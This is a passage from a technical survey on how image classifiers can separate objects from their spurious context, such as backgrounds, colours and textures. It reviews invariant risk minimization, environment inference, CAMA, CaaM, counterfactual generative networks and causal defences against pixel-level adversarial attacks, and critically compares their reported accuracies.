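$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

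The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment. When shape is causal, a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in each, so the constraint removes colour and keeps shape.

This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

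$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2_{\,w=1} \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $w$ is a dummy number fixed at 1 that multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how fast the error would change if $w$ moved away from 1. A network that relied on colour with 85% confidence would be overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Rescaling its output would reduce the error in each environment, so the penalty would be above zero in both. On the coloured digits, this method raised accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% on test images where the colours mostly pointed to the wrong label.

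Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for linear models only, that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones. Their proof needs diverse environments, about as many as the data has dimensions, although two were enough in their experiments. Splitting one data set at random doesn't create usable environments, because both halves have the same correlations.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharper condition in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and $d_e$ spurious features. In environment $e$, the spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the image is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only causal features when $E > d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. It fails to find this classifier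 when $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent.

An example with two environments and two spurious features shows how IRM can fail. Suppose the blueness of the background and the amount of sky average 1 and 2 for waterbirds in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. The averages for landbirds are the negatives of these, and all the variances are 1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so IRM's constraint allows it. Adding the sum to the causal features also lowers the training error, so the IRM objective is lower when the classifier uses it. In a third environment where the waterbird averages are −1 and −2, the sum would predict the wrong bird.

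In general, a combination of spurious features with weights $p$ passes the test if

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the same non-zero number throughout. These are $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and they have a solution whenever $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. If the spurious features are predictive enough, a classifier that uses nothing else can even make fewer training errors than the correct one. Photographs are likely to have far more spurious features than anyone has environments.

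For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only causal features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. It matches the correct classifier on all but a tiny fraction of the training images, so the penalty is almost the same for both. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a plainly trained classifier, and it can be wrong on almost every image if the spurious correlations reverse. The proof shows that such a classifier exists and nearly satisfies the objective, but not whether training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances and do worse than plain training.

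More recent theory focuses on how much the environments differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a diversity measure $\gamma$ based on how much the average of each spurious feature changes between environments when the causal features are held fixed. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the causal features. In one of the paper's linear models, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of examples needed. The environments must also differ in enough directions, because a large change in one spurious feature gives no information about another that stays the same.

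Zhou and colleagues also prove that the causal feature may be impractical to find even when the data are sufficient to identify it. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm could, even with only two environments. The proof assumes that a related search problem is hard, which is unproved, and it covers only these specially constructed cases.

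### Can a method infer the environments?

Few image collections record environments, so several methods try to infer them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) trains an ordinary classifier, divides the images into environments according to how that classifier behaves, and then looks for features that are stable across them. It assumes that the first classifier relies mainly on spurious features. Another method, learning from failures, gives extra weight to images that a simple classifier gets wrong.

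Lin and colleagues tested both on the two kinds of coloured digits. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape causal | Test accuracy, colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

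Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the first classifier in EIIL relies on it and the method then treats it as spurious. Colour is actually spurious in only one of the two data sets. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, did well on both.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers environments from side information $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. It searches for the division of the data, $\rho(Z)$, that makes the current features look least stable. Writing $H(Y|X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, they prove that ZIN needs two conditions:

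$$H(Y|X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y|X_v) \quad \text{for every division } \rho,$$

$$H(Y|X_s) - H(Y|X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some division } \rho.$$

The first condition requires that side information add nothing about the label once the causal features $X_v$ are known. The second requires that, for each spurious feature $X_s$, some division of the images shows the feature to be unstable. The class label can't serve as side information, because it breaks the first condition. Nor can a scheme like EIIL's that assigns each image to an environment individually. With further technical assumptions the two conditions are also sufficient, but Lin and colleagues have no proof for general non-linear features.

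Another test of ZIN used photographs of faces where smiling was correlated with gender in the training set. ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotated attribute as side information, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% with seven attributes. IRM reached 75.0% when it was given environments based on gender itself.

### Pairs of images and unpaired collections

Augmentation provides another kind of information. It means making altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define content as whatever the alterations never change, and style as whatever they may change. For an image $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde x$, they train a network $g$ to minimise

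$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\big\|^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term makes the two representations agree, which removes style. The entropy term $H$ spreads the representations out, which makes the network less likely to discard content. At the minimum, $g(x)$ is an invertible recoding of the content. The proof requires that content and style be smooth functions of the image, that every style feature have some chance of changing, and that the designer know how many dimensions the content has. It allows content and style to be correlated, as ducks and ponds are.

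The choice of alterations then determines what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes with seven classes of object. With small random crops alone, the representation predicted the background colour almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 1.00) but the object's class with an accuracy of only 0.14, about the same as guessing. Crops move and cut the object but don't change the background colour. When they combined small crops with colour distortion, the accuracy for class rose to 1.00 and the $R^2$ for background colour fell to 0.02.

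On real photographs, neither alteration would change the background from a lake to a forest. Someone has to replace the background to make it count as style, which requires knowing where the bird is.

Some recent results require only separate collections of images, not pairs. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that content has the same distribution in every collection while style varies enough between them. Earlier proofs also required content and style to be independent, or each to affect different parts of the data. This paper instead requires small changes in content and small changes in style to move the image in perpendicular directions. If the directions are only approximately perpendicular, the theory still recovers the content, but traces of content can leak into the style representation. Collections of lakeshore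 and forest photographs would violate the assumption that content has the same distribution in each, because the lakeshore collection contains more ducks as well as more water.

Other work relaxes different conditions. The tutorial *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a proof that doesn't require knowing the number of content and style dimensions, provided the representation is sparse. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) shows that factors can be identified even when they depend on one another, but only if the mixtures are linear and the collections are diverse enough.

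### A few labels for the spurious feature

The most direct remedy is to annotate the spurious feature on some of the images. In the rotated example, $z_2 = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, so if someone measured the amount of water in two suitable images, a network that had learned $u$ and $v$ could solve for the two weights and recover $z_2$. Real networks mix features in more complicated ways and need more labels. Annotation also resolves the coloured-digit example, because labelling colour as spurious identifies which of the two features to ignore.

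*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that many correction methods need these labels for at least a representative subset of images, and that the labels are rarely available. In the study, labels inferred with a clustering method were much less accurate on some data sets than on the simplest one. Even a representative subset can require labelling many images, since a random 5% of the Waterbirds training images would contain only about three waterbirds on land.

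### What a designer has to assume

A network can find the spurious signal from images and class labels alone only if its designer has assumed some detectable difference between spurious and causal features. EIIL, for example, assumes that an ordinary classifier learns the spurious features first. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* uses a network that makes its own data splits, but it also needs an assumption about which features will vary between those splits.

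Many designs also penalise any information that C and S share, which works poorly when the true features are correlated. If landbirds and waterbirds were equally common and 95% of them had the matching background, the type of bird and the type of background would share about 0.71 bits of information out of a possible 1. A network that separated them correctly would be penalised for this shared information and could score worse than one that mixed them.

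The size of C matters too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a representation with too few dimensions lost some of the content, while one with too many encoded style in the extra ones. The right number of dimensions is rarely known for photographs.

A designer can test such assumptions by building a second data set in which the causal and spurious features are swapped, as Lin and colleagues did with shape and colour. If the network treats colour as spurious in both data sets, that result comes from its design and will be correct only for data where colour really is spurious.

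## How do networks separate an object from its context, and what do they gain?

Researchers have used different methods to supply the information that class labels lack. CAMA relies on an assumed causal graph, CaaM compares groups of training images, and counterfactual generative networks use a network already trained to find objects. None of the three involves attacks on the training images.

Each design beat an ordinary network in its developers' tests, but a new design usually changes several things at once. It may have more capacity, train on more varied images or adapt to the test data, and any of these can raise accuracy even if the network doesn't separate the object from its context. Some of the tests rule out these explanations much better than others.

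### CAMA: a variable for the manipulation

Zhang and colleagues based the causal manipulation augmented model (CAMA) on the causal graph in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. CAMA is a generative classifier, which models how each label produces an image, whereas an ordinary (discriminative) classifier predicts the label directly from the image.

Write $x$ for the image and $y$, $z$ and $m$ for its three causes in that graph: the digit, the handwriting style and the manipulation, such as a shift to one side. The model is

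$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x|y,z,m).$$

The first three factors are separate because digit, style and manipulation are independent in the model. The last factor is a neural network that generates an image from these three variables. Neither $z$ nor $m$ affects the correct label, so together they correspond to S.

Unaltered training digits involve no manipulation, so Zhang and colleagues set $m$ to 0 when training on them, which they write as $do(m=0)$. The style is harder to handle because nobody has labelled it. The probability of an image is a sum over every possible style, which is too large to compute, so a second network, $q$, proposes styles that fit the image. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that is never larger than the logarithm of the true probability:

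$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y,m=0)}\left[\log \frac{p(x|y,z,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z|x,y,m=0)}\right].$$

To classify a new picture, CAMA samples a manipulation and then, for each of the ten digits, samples styles and estimates how likely that digit is to produce the picture. Bayes' rule converts these estimates into probabilities for the digits. If the logarithms of the estimates were −100 for a 7, −103 for a 1 and far lower for the rest, the odds would be $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of a 7.

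A shifted 7 is a problem for this method because the network has only learned to draw centred digits. The ELBO above doesn't even include a term for recognising manipulations. Zhang and colleagues therefore continue the training at test time, using the shifted pictures without their labels. They maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\text{ELBO}(x,y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\Big[\log \sum_c \exp \text{ELBO}(x,y_c)\Big],$$

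where the sum runs over the possible labels $y_c$ and $\alpha$ weights the two sets of images. The second term is high when the model can account for a shifted picture under at least one label. This fine-tuning changes only the parts of the network that process $m$. The model can therefore learn what a shift does to a picture, but the parts that represent a 7 stay as they were.

CAMA was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits before fine-tuning, and clearly more accurate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim any advantage on new manipulations without fine-tuning. They normally fine-tuned on half of the shifted test images, although 1% was enough for the model to learn a vertical shift.

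So most of the gain on shifted digits came from adaptation at test time. Separation may make the adaptation work by confining the changes to $m$, but these experiments can't confirm that, because Zhang and colleagues didn't adapt the ordinary network to the test images and report no version of CAMA that fine-tuned all its parts.

The experiments with shifted digits in the training set are better evidence for separation. Ordinary networks trained on one kind of shift, horizontal or vertical, often became worse at handling the other, but CAMA trained on horizontal shifts remained robust to vertical ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave CAMA a shifted digit and set $m$ to 0, it redrew the same digit in the centre, so $m$ had captured the shift and not the digit's identity.

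In tests on artificial data that weren't images, putting some variables in the wrong place in the assumed graph made CAMA less robust. It still beat an ordinary network when there were few mistakes.

The results against adversarial attacks look stronger. On MNIST digits altered with FGSM or PGD, CAMA was far more accurate than an ordinary network even though it had trained only on unaltered digits. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy by a further 20–40% without changing its accuracy on unaltered digits.

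But these attacks don't fit CAMA's own graph, in which $m$ doesn't depend on $y$, because the attacker uses the correct label to choose the alteration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks. The fine-tuning also used all the attacked images, which must have been made before it began, so the defender could study the attack but the attacker couldn't attack the updated network.

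CAMA's advantage before fine-tuning doesn't depend on separating out the manipulation either. With the manipulation variable $m$ fixed at 0 throughout training, CAMA learns an ordinary generative model of digits with a label and a style. Zhang and colleagues compared this version with two discriminative classifiers that also have hidden variables. The classifiers did about as well on vertical shifts but much worse against PGD attacks, and the researchers attribute the difference to CAMA's generative structure.

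A generative structure may also help with context shift. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report state-of-the-art results on five image and text benchmarks with distribution shift. Their classifiers model causal and spurious features together, without trying to separate them. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on spurious features, while a generative model has to account for everything in the image.

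CAMA's image experiments cover only MNIST and a two-class task, telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues chose two classes because similar generative classifiers score below 50% on all ten classes. On unaltered images, CAMA scored 88.85% on the two-class task, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network with twice as many channels. CAMA was much more accurate than that network under attack. Fine-tuning usually added another 5–8 points, but not against PGD with a limit of 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255. Zhang and colleagues had also trained CAMA on images with random noise for this task, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

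### CaaM: attention and its complement

An attention module multiplies a network's internal features by weights between 0 and 1, so that later layers respond mainly to the features with high weights. The causal attention module (CaaM), the design proposed in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, also keeps what ordinary attention suppresses. If $x$ now stands for the features and $z$ for the attention scores, the two signals are

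$$c = \text{sigmoid}(z) \odot x, \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}(-z) \odot x,$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The two weights always add up to 1. A feature with a score of 2, for example, sends 88% of its strength to $c$ and 12% to $s$.

Training has to separate causal from spurious features, because this arithmetic doesn't. Reversing the sign of every score would swap $c$ and $s$, and if every score were 2, the two signals would be the same features at different strengths. Training alternates between a step that minimises errors and one that maximises them. The paper calls this adversarial training for that reason, though it involves no attacks on the images.

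The first step, called the Mini-Game, updates the network while the training images stay in fixed groups, or splits. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- the classification error when a classifier uses $c$ and $s$ together;
- the error from $c$ alone in each split, plus a penalty if the best classifier differs between splits;
- the error from $s$ alone, which trains only a classifier and leaves the attention unchanged.

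The second step, the Maxi-Game, keeps the network fixed and moves images between splits to find the grouping in which predictions from $s$ are least stable. If $s$ contains the background in a dataset like Waterbirds, one split might get the birds on matching backgrounds and the other the birds on mismatched ones. Water would then predict waterbirds in the first split and landbirds in the second. In the next Mini-Game, the penalty discourages $c$ from using water.

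CaaM gets its first splits from a network trained in the standard way, assuming that the network relies partly on context. This resembles EIIL, but CaaM repeats the process for 5 to 20 rounds and uses only $s$ to form the later splits. The repetition is meant to prevent over-adjustment, in which a network that learns to ignore the sky also ignores spread wings. Later rounds can put birds with spread wings in every split, which makes wings a stable feature again.

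This is somewhat circular, since good splits and a good separation each require the other. The paper argues that they improve each other, but its proof shows little more than that a perfect separation would be stable once training had reached it.

The main test uses ten kinds of animal from NICO. Each animal appears in seven contexts in the training set, some of them very rare, and in three further contexts only at test time. The other tests use networks trained on the nine classes of ImageNet-9. For the "unbiased" score, the researchers grouped the test images by texture and averaged the accuracy over the groups, so this isn't the test with swapped backgrounds. These are the accuracies with ResNet18, an 18-layer network:

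| Method | NICO | ImageNet-9, unbiased | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 42.61% | 94.40% | 33.67% |
| Ordinary attention | 42.46% | 94.09% | 34.31% |
| Mixup | 41.46% | 94.79% | 37.71% |
| IRM, fixed splits | 41.46% | 94.41% | 33.52% |
| Unshuffling, fixed splits | 43.00% | 94.33% | 34.41% |
| CaaM, fixed splits | 45.77% | 94.96% | 35.60% |
| CaaM, its own splits | 46.62% | 95.83% | 38.55% |

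These networks score much higher on ImageNet-A than DenseNet-121, which scored roughly 2%, because they choose among nine broad classes instead of many narrow ones.

Extra capacity probably doesn't explain CaaM's gain. CaaM has 11.29 million parameters, compared with 11.27 million for ordinary attention, although it uses about 22% more computation per image. With random splits instead of the Maxi-Game, its NICO score was 43.38%, less than one percentage point above ordinary attention, so most of the improvement depends on informative splits. Restarting the network's weights in every round also reduced the score, to 44.46%.

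Informative splits alone weren't enough, though. Unshuffling uses the same kind of penalty as CaaM's Mini-Game but has no second signal. When both methods used fixed splits, Unshuffling scored 43.00% on NICO and CaaM, without its two alternating games, scored 45.77%. This 2.77-point difference is the paper's closest measure of the two signals' benefit. Learning the splits added only another 0.85 points.

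IRM did worse than the plain network on NICO, even though its splits were based on the annotated contexts. The researchers sorted the images by context and cut the list into a few equal parts, usually four, so each part mixed several contexts. Giving each context its own split worked much worse, because many animals never appear in some of the contexts. The researchers attribute IRM's poor result to over-adjustment. Having so few splits may also have hurt it, since Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail when spurious features outnumber environments.

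The results on ImageNet-A are weaker evidence for separation. CaaM gained 4.24 points of accuracy over ordinary attention, but Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images and their labels, improved the plain network by nearly as much, 4.04 points, without separating objects from context. On NICO, however, Mixup did worse than the plain network.

CaaM also raised the accuracy of a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another, from 35.62% to 37.61% on NICO and from 31.28% to 32.38% on ImageNet-A. With ResNet18, its relative gain over ordinary attention was larger on rare and unseen contexts (13.37%) than on common ones (9.64%), as one would expect if the network had come to rely less on context. CaaM still misclassified more than half of the NICO test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

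To check what $c$ represents, the researchers measured how much of the strongest attention fell inside a box around the object in ImageNet-9. The share rose from 69.73% with ordinary attention to 78.37% with CaaM. This supports the claim that $c$ concentrates on objects, but it doesn't show whether $s$ also contains information about them. The paper includes no tests against attacks on pixel values, so none of these gains are evidence of adversarial robustness.

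### Counterfactual generative networks: recombining the parts

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, separate object and background in the training images instead of inside the classifier. Their generator draws the shape, texture and background of a picture with different networks. It then combines them by a fixed rule:

$$X = M \odot F + (1-M) \odot B.$$

The mask $M$ is close to 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, $F$ is a sheet of the object's texture, and $B$ is a background. The mask acts as a stencil that gives the texture the object's shape.

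During training, all three networks receive the same label, and the combined picture has to match one from BigGAN, an existing image generator. Each part also has its own objective. The mask must be nearly black and white and cover 10% to 90% of the picture. The texture must resemble a grid of small patches taken from the area the mask marks as the object. For the background, Sauer and Geiger use U2-Net, a network trained on 10,553 images to find the most prominent object in a picture. They adjust the background until U2-Net no longer finds one.

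U2-Net provides the object's location, which class labels don't. The individual objectives are also necessary. Without the background objective, the images scored higher on a standard measure of image quality (195.6 compared with 130.2), but the mask collapsed and the parts were no longer separate.

Once the generator is trained, Sauer and Geiger give each part a different label. A picture might have the shape of a rabbit, the texture of a cabbage and a valley behind it. With 1,000 classes this allows a billion combinations. A classifier can't use the texture or the background to identify the shape in such pictures, because neither is correlated with the shape.

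They first tested this on three versions of MNIST. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training set. Double-coloured MNIST also gives each digit its own background colour, and Wildlife MNIST uses striped and veined textures instead of colours. In the test sets, only the shape predicts the label, and random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Training images or method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
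|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original plus ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original plus recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |

The second row is a control, because its generated images keep the original correlations. They barely help, so more data alone can't explain the gain, which depends on recombining parts that the generator has separated. The classifier is an ordinary network with no C or S.

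The comparison with IRM is less fair, because Sauer and Geiger specified in advance that shape was the causal feature, whereas IRM had to infer it from the environments. In an appendix, they dropped this assumption for double-coloured MNIST. They trained one classifier for each feature and tested them all in environments where the colours matched the label 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82.47% to 90.16%. Shape is therefore the causal feature by IRM's criterion, which is stability across environments.

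Two replications tested how reliable the generator is. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, closely reproduced the published accuracies on all three versions of MNIST when they used the original trained generators. When they trained new generators with the supplied settings, accuracy on coloured MNIST was only 68.96%.

In *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) traced a similar problem to masks that collapsed into a black disc with a white border. The classifier was more accurate when more digits had a working mask. After they added a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the image, average accuracy on coloured MNIST recovered to 89.8%. These failures support the claim that separation causes the gain, since the benefit shrank when the separation broke down.

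On ImageNet the benefits were smaller, and accuracy fell. Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and recombined pictures, with three output layers that predict the shape, texture and background labels. Averaging the three gave an accuracy of 73.98% on ordinary ImageNet images, down from 76.13% for the standard network. The output layer for shape learned to favour shape. On pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, it predicted the shape label 54.82% of the time, compared with 21.39% for the standard network.

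They also used the ImageNet-9 background test:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet plus recombined images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
| Mixed-Rand images only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

The recombined images reduced the background gap by 4 points, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points. The other 2.8 points came from lower accuracy when the background suited the object. The classifier in the last row is an extreme case of the same problem, since it barely depends on the background but is less accurate on every version of the test. Sauer and Geiger did not repeat their control with ordinary generated images on ImageNet, so the effect of recombination is less certain there than on MNIST.

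Bagad and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on recombined images and a small subset of the real ones. Its accuracy fell from 3.4% to 1.4% on ImageNet-A, from 24.1% to 11.8% on a collection of sketches, and from 75.6% to 56.8% on ordinary images. They didn't fine-tune a network on the small subset alone, so the drop in accuracy may be due to having too few real images.

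Another possible reason for the lower accuracy on ImageNet is that texture is often causal in photographs. A zebra's stripes are part of the zebra, whereas the stripes in Wildlife MNIST are spurious because Sauer and Geiger added them. An output layer trained to identify a shape regardless of its texture learns to ignore stripes. The generated pictures are also unrealistic, and Sauer and Geiger say they aren't good enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet.

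*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by cutting objects out of real photographs, so each object keeps its own texture. A segmentation network uses the class name to find the object, and another network fills the hole left in the background. During training, the method pastes each object onto varying backgrounds at a random position and size. The classifiers are again ordinary networks.

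With basic augmentation, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, from 69.5% to 75.5%. With much stronger standard augmentations, ViT-B stayed at 81.9%, while the larger ViT-L improved from 79.3% to 82.4%. Across several architectures, accuracy on benchmarks of shifted images rose by roughly 2 to 19 points. Some of that gain may come from changes in the objects' position and size, which the method varies along with the backgrounds.

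## How is separation used against adversarial attacks, and what does it add?

Several groups have designed causal methods specifically to defend against adversarial attacks. Most add a causal component to a technique that already gives some robustness, such as adversarial training, random noise or a diffusion model. Comparing each defence with and without the causal component, under the same attack, therefore shows what that component adds. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

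### CausalAdv: a second classifier on the leftover features

Zhang, Gong and colleagues turned their graph of content and style into a training method, CausalAdv. Write $r(x)$ for the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer. The two signals are

$$C = W_c\,r(x), \qquad S = W_s\,r(x) + \sigma n,$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. $W_c$ is the network's ordinary final layer, so C is one score per class. $W_s$ projects onto the orthogonal complement of $W_c$, which consists of all the directions that the final layer ignores. In a ResNet-18, $r(x)$ has 512 numbers and CIFAR-10 needs only ten scores, so S covers at least 502 dimensions.

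The projection is meant to make C and S independent, as content and style are in the graph. Zhang, Gong and colleagues prove that it does if $r(x)$ is normally distributed and the definition of "orthogonal" accounts for its covariance. But this construction does not identify the object. C is whatever the final layer uses and S is the rest, so if the final layer relies on a pond, C includes the pond.

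Training minimises the average of four classification errors. Write $x'$ for the attacked image, $h$ for the classifier that uses C, $g$ for a second classifier that uses S, and $\ell$ for the error:

$$\ell(h(x'),y) + \gamma\,\ell(h(x),y) + \lambda\Big[\ell(g(x'),y) + \beta\,\ell(g(x),y)\Big].$$

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 0, only the first term is left, which is standard adversarial training. The terms in $\lambda$ are the causal component. They train S to predict the correct label on both attacked and unaltered images. Although the method attributes attacks to style, these terms aim to make the association between style and label the same on both kinds of image, not to remove it. Both classifiers use the same $r(x)$, so training $g$ also changes the features available to $h$.

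This is hard to reconcile with the independence of C and S. Two signals that both predict the label well must share information about it, so the better $g$ becomes, the less independent C and S can be.

The noise in S never has to be sampled if $g$ is linear. Averaging over it gives an upper limit on the error, which is the error of a classifier with the probabilities

$$P(y=i) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot\mu}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j\cdot\mu \,+\, \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w_j-w_i\|^2}},$$

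where $\mu$ is S without its noise and $w_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$. The extra term raises the score of every rival class, so the correct class has to win by a wider margin.

There are two versions. CausalAdv-M adds the causal component to standard adversarial training. CausalAdv-T adds it to TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give attacked images the same answers as unaltered ones. The fair baselines are therefore standard adversarial training and TRADES. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-18, taken at the point in training where each network was most robust:

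| Method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 51.00% |
| CausalAdv-M, linear $g$ | 80.68% | 53.36% | 51.41% |
| CausalAdv-M, neural network as $g$ | 80.42% | 54.44% | 52.51% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 51.39% |
| CausalAdv-T, linear $g$ | 80.31% | 54.31% | 52.25% |
| CausalAdv-T, neural network as $g$ | 81.22% | 54.55% | 52.95% |

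CausalAdv-M loses 3.14 points of accuracy on unaltered images but gains 2.52 against PGD and 1.51 against CW. CausalAdv-T loses only 0.17 points on unaltered images. The main results use a neural network as $g$, although the formula for the noise covers only a linear $g$. With a linear $g$, CausalAdv-M gains just 0.41 points against CW.

AutoAttack is the stronger test. On WRN-34-10, a wider and deeper network, CausalAdv-M raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58% to 51.56%, and CausalAdv-T raised it from 52.46% to 54.09%. AutoAttack is suitable for both defences because they are deterministic at test time. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also tried an attack that targeted their whole training objective, but it reduced accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Taking more steps had a larger effect, with 100-step PGD reducing accuracy to 48.05%.

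These gains are small but probably real, though it is harder to tell whether they come from separating content from style. Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training because they overfit. By the end of training, accuracy against PGD had fallen from 51.92% to 46.38% with standard adversarial training, but only from 54.44% to 51.82% with CausalAdv-M. A second classifier trained on otherwise unused features could reduce overfitting regardless of what those features represent. Replacing the orthogonal complement with a random projection would test this, but the published ablations only remove whole terms from the objective.

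### DICE and a conflicting re-test

DICE, a 2022 defence by Ren, Chen and colleagues, is closer to back-door adjustment. It uses the network's gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each part of the image, to build a mask that divides the image into causal and confounding parts. DICE stores the confounding parts in a buffer and trains the network on causal parts combined with samples from the buffer, so that the same object features appear alongside many different spurious ones. The mask is the weak point, because gradients show which features the network relies on, and these may be spurious. If the network relies on a pond in the background, the mask will label the pond as causal.

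DICE also involves adversarial training, so its fair baseline is the same network trained against the same attacks without the mask and buffer. A later comparison covers both DICE and CausalAdv. It comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, who were testing a competing defence of their own:

| Defence | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, l-infinity | AutoAttack, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
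| CausalAdv-M | 70.22% | 24.36% | 49.10% |
| CausalAdv-T | 83.71% | 8.76% | 21.95% |
| DICE | 82.85% | 37.51% | 41.58% |

The re-test's figures for CausalAdv are far below the 51.56% and 54.09% that its developers reported. The re-test may not have reproduced the original networks. The re-tested CausalAdv-M is 15 points less accurate on unaltered images than the original WRN-34-10 version, which scored 85.24%. CausalAdv is adversarial training with extra terms, so an accuracy of 8.76% suggests a problem in training or set-up. Still, the re-test shows that CausalAdv's robustness is not easy to reproduce.

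### Instrumental variables instead of separation

Tang and colleagues decided against explicitly separating causal from spurious features, which they consider an unsolved problem. They instead use an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics for estimating a causal effect when the confounder cannot be observed.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, explain the idea with a study by the economist David Card. People with more education earn more, but ability and family background affect both education and pay. Card used distance to the nearest college as an instrument, because living near a college makes people more likely to study and supposedly affects their pay in no other way. If people who live near colleges earn more, education is the likely reason.

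In a linear model, let $u$ be the hidden confounder and $r$ the instrument, and suppose that

$$x = a\,r + b\,u + e, \qquad y = w\,x + v\,u,$$

where $e$ is the part of $x$ that depends on neither. We want $w$, the causal effect of $x$ on $y$. Changing $r$ from $r_1$ to $r_2$ while $u$ and $e$ stay the same gives

$$y_1 - y_2 = w\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the confounder cancels. This requires an instrument that is independent of $u$ and affects $y$ only through $x$.

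#### CiiV

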